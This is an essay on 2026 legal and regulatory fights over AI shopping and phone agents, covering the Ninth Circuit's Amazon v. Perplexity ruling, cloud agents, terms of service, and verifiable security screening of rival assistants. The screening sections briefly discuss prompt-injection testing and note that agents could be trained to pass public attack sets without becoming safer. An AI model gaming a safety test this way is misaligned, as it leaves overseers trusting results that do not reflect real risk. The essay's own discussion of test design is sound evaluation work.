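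On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon an injunction that barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data its agents had obtained there (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). Perplexity argued that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising and its efforts to sell customers more. The injunction never fully took effect because the appeals court put it on hold.

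On 4 August 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that "whoever" means a person or company and that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool. They then asked whether Perplexity had used the tool to access Amazon's computers.

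Following a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions but never communicated directly with Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the user was the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason, even though that law may define access more broadly.

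Two earlier cases had reached different results. In 2016 the same court held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to make messages appear on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to the messages. The judges observed that the 2016 court had assumed, without examining the question, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. In the other case, a district court found that a browser extension did not access Facebook's computers when it collected data that Facebook had already sent to its users, but the Assistant does more than collect data.

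The hacking law has criminal as well as civil penalties, so the judges resolved the remaining doubt with the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. The judges warned that if Perplexity had broken the law, prosecutors might also be able to charge ordinary shoppers with helping.

Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which could damage Amazon's reputation. The judges found this rather abstract, partly because shoppers who chose to use the Assistant might well blame the Assistant for a bad purchase. Perplexity said it had fixed the reported security risks and that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them. Only one of the risks in the expert's statement involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. The judges still accepted the statement as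 some evidence that the Assistant could introduce security risks.

The appeals court refused to reconsider its ruling on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the district court, where Amazon could still win with different evidence or a different legal claim. The ruling concerned two laws and one product at an early stage of the case, so *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) overstates its effect in saying that retailers now face agents that "no statute lets them bar".

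### Agents that run in the cloud

The ruling depends heavily on Comet running on the user's own machine. The judges described how data passed between the three computers and explicitly left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might gain entry to Amazon's servers through its control of the Assistant. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Tool or Intruder* (2026), considers the direct connection decisive and warns that the result could differ if an agent contacted a website from its provider's servers.

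Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, an arrangement the court did not consider. When a user sends Muse to a shop, a computer that Meta owns contacts the shop's servers. Part of the court's reasoning would still help Meta, because Muse is also a tool that acts on a user's request. But Meta could not argue that its computers never communicated with the shop, and the shop could say the case resembles Power Ventures.

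Other cases could support either side. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling as a better precedent than the one it replaced. In comments on the same article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a copyright case about Cablevision, which stored television recordings on its own equipment for its customers. The court decided that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. By the same reasoning, a Muse user might count as the one visiting the shop.

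Goldman also discusses a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. The facts are unclear, but Goldman's interpretation is that the brokers ran the software while RMG routed their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder to block. Courts may therefore have to examine how much each agent provider helps its users, which would be expensive and produce inconsistent results.

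For now, the law favors agents that run in the user's own browser over agents that run on the provider's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises agent providers to avoid direct connections between their computers and the websites their agents use. This is sensible legal advice, but the design it favors may not be the safest for users. An agent in the user's own browser can often use every signed-in account and leaves fewer traces, while a separate machine in the cloud can be limited to the accounts a task needs.

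### What Amazon's terms can still forbid

The court declined to ban the Assistant, but its ruling does not require Amazon to let agents in. Amazon can try to detect and block the Assistant, and the judges wrote in a footnote that the company can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. If those terms forbid shopping with an outside agent, Amazon could close the account of a customer who uses one, and the customer might lose their order history and stored purchases.

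Agent providers can be sued too. Ropes & Gray says a website could still bring claims for breach of contract, unfair competition or trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property. Wilson Sonsini adds copyright law's ban on getting around technical protections. LinkedIn used a contract claim against hiQ, a company that collected public profiles from its site. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the hacking law in 2022, but later that year the district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban against hiQ.

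Goldman sees a difficult choice over whether websites should be able to forbid agents by contract. If every site can, people may break the rules unknowingly, because few read the terms of each site they visit. But Amazon made its wishes very clear, and a company that runs servers needs some power to turn away hostile visitors. Goldman expects companies to claim more of that power than they need.

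The problem in the dispute over the user-agent string arises with any system that identifies agents. A shop can use an agent's digital signature to trace a false order, but it can also use the signature to block every agent except its own. Agent providers will be reluctant to identify their agents honestly if doing so usually gets them blocked. A rule that required agents to identify themselves would work better if it also stopped large platforms from blocking them without a good reason.

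### Open access against security screening

| | Android | WhatsApp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rival's agent could reach | The screen, many apps' data and actions across the phone | Messages that people send to it | The shopper's account |
| Arguments for keeping rivals out or charging them | Privacy and security | Technical pressure, then fair payment | Security and the quality of shopping |
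| Result in 2026 | Google must open 11 features | Meta must restore free access for now | Amazon can't rely on two hacking laws for now |
| Control that the platform keeps | Certification for five features | The terms that applied before October 2025 | Terms of service and technical blocks |

In all three cases, the company that controls entry also benefits from keeping rivals out, so its own statements are weak evidence for its security concerns, though the concerns may still be valid. The Commission rejected Meta's technical argument, and the Ninth Circuit called Amazon's evidence of cyber risks weak. Both findings are provisional, and neither concerned an agent with access as deep as Android will offer.

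Open access limits a platform's power because the platform can no longer choose which assistants succeed. It also gives deep permissions on people's phones to more companies, which will vary more in skill and honesty. Android's decision relies partly on users to manage this risk, since they must consent before an assistant gets each feature. But a consent screen can't show how an assistant will behave when it reads a hostile message, and few people could judge that for themselves.

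Screening can catch some dangerous agents before users install them, but it also makes mistakes. Suppose 200 assistants apply for screen automation and 20 of them are unsafe. A test that catches 80% of the unsafe ones and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones would let 4 unsafe assistants through and reject 18 safe ones.

| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe assistants | 4 | 16 |
| Safe assistants | 162 | 18 |

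The test prevents a good deal of harm, because all 20 unsafe assistants would get in without it. But more than half of the 34 assistants it rejects are safe. If the platform also rejected its three strongest rivals for no good reason, total rejections would rise to 37. Nobody could detect this from the total alone, because the test already rejects so many safe assistants by mistake.

A stricter pass mark keeps out more unsafe agents but also rejects more safe ones, while a better test would reduce both errors. How strict the pass mark should be depends on what the agent can reach. Rejecting some safe assistants makes sense if it prevents an unsafe one from controlling people's banking apps. For an assistant that only answers messages on WhatsApp, the same strictness would mostly protect Meta from competition.

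Screening mistakes also harm users. If a platform admits an unsafe agent, users may lose money or private data. If it rejects a good one, they are left with the platform's own agent, including its faults, and may never learn what they missed. Harm from unsafe agents leads to complaints and headlines, so a platform that wanted only to avoid blame would reject too many applicants even if it had no rivals.

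### Conditions for verifiable screening

In its 2025 decision on Apple, the Commission wrote that "absent verifiability, the gatekeeper retains broad discretion to abuse its power". Screening is verifiable if someone independent of the platform can repeat an assessment and reach the same result. The Android scheme meets some of the conditions for verifiability, but its detailed terms are not yet public.

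| Condition | How an outsider could check it | Position under the Android decision |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable criteria | Run the test and compare the score with the pass mark | Google must set precise criteria, but phrases such as "adequately hardened" contain no pass mark |
| Equal treatment | Compare the rival's results with those of the platform's own agent | Criteria must not discriminate; published results for Gemini would help to prove it |
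| Independent testers and appeals | See who appoints and pays them | Outside certifiers take part, but Google approves them and appoints the appeals body |
| Reasons for each refusal or suspension | Repeat the failed test with the evidence supplied | Assessments have a four-week limit; the evidence needed for a suspension is vague |
| Public figures | Look for patterns in refusals and delays | Google has to publish its final terms, but most progress reports can stay private |

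A measurable criterion for prompt injection could be the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of attempts. The test should also include harmless tasks, so that an agent can't pass by doing very little. If all the attacks were public, developers could train their agents to pass without making them safer in general. An independent tester could keep some attacks secret, use them on every applicant and publish them afterwards so that rejected companies could check the result.

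Testing Gemini in the same way would be especially informative, provided the tests used the same permissions and kinds of task. If Gemini failed a standard that Google set for others, either the standard would be too strict or Gemini would be too dangerous for the features it already has. Testing Gemini would therefore give Google a reason to choose a pass mark that reflects real risks.

A certificate also becomes out of date, because an agent that passed in May may behave differently after an update in June. Repeating the full assessment after each small change would slow down security fixes. A reasonable approach would be to run a short automatic test after every update and the full assessment after a change of model or a serious incident.

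Google needs to be able to suspend an agent quickly if it is stealing passwords. But even a temporary suspension could badly damage a small rival, because its users' automations would stop working. The suspension could therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, unless an independent body has examined the evidence and upheld the suspension. Google should give the agent's provider that evidence immediately, leaving out any details that would help attackers. The same rule should apply to Google's own assistant, although someone other than Google would have to enforce it.

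Platforms could also screen agents separately for each kind of access. An assistant that can't yet resist hostile web pages might still be safe enough to add calendar events or to work only in apps the user has selected. Rejecting it for one kind of access should not exclude it from the rest. This would let a new company gain users and experience while it improves its assistant, and leave the platform with fewer grounds for a complete ban.

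The cost of certification will matter most to small developers and open-source projects. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google may require a developer to keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and to have "policies and processes" for monitoring its assistant's resilience. A large company can hire people to document this, but a group of volunteers may have a safer agent and no compliance staff. It may also be unclear who should apply when anyone can modify the program. The agent advocates that Kapoor and colleagues want could struggle to get certified even if they are loyal to their users and resist attacks well. A free public test that developers can run before they apply would help, as would an outside fund to pay for the independent assessment.
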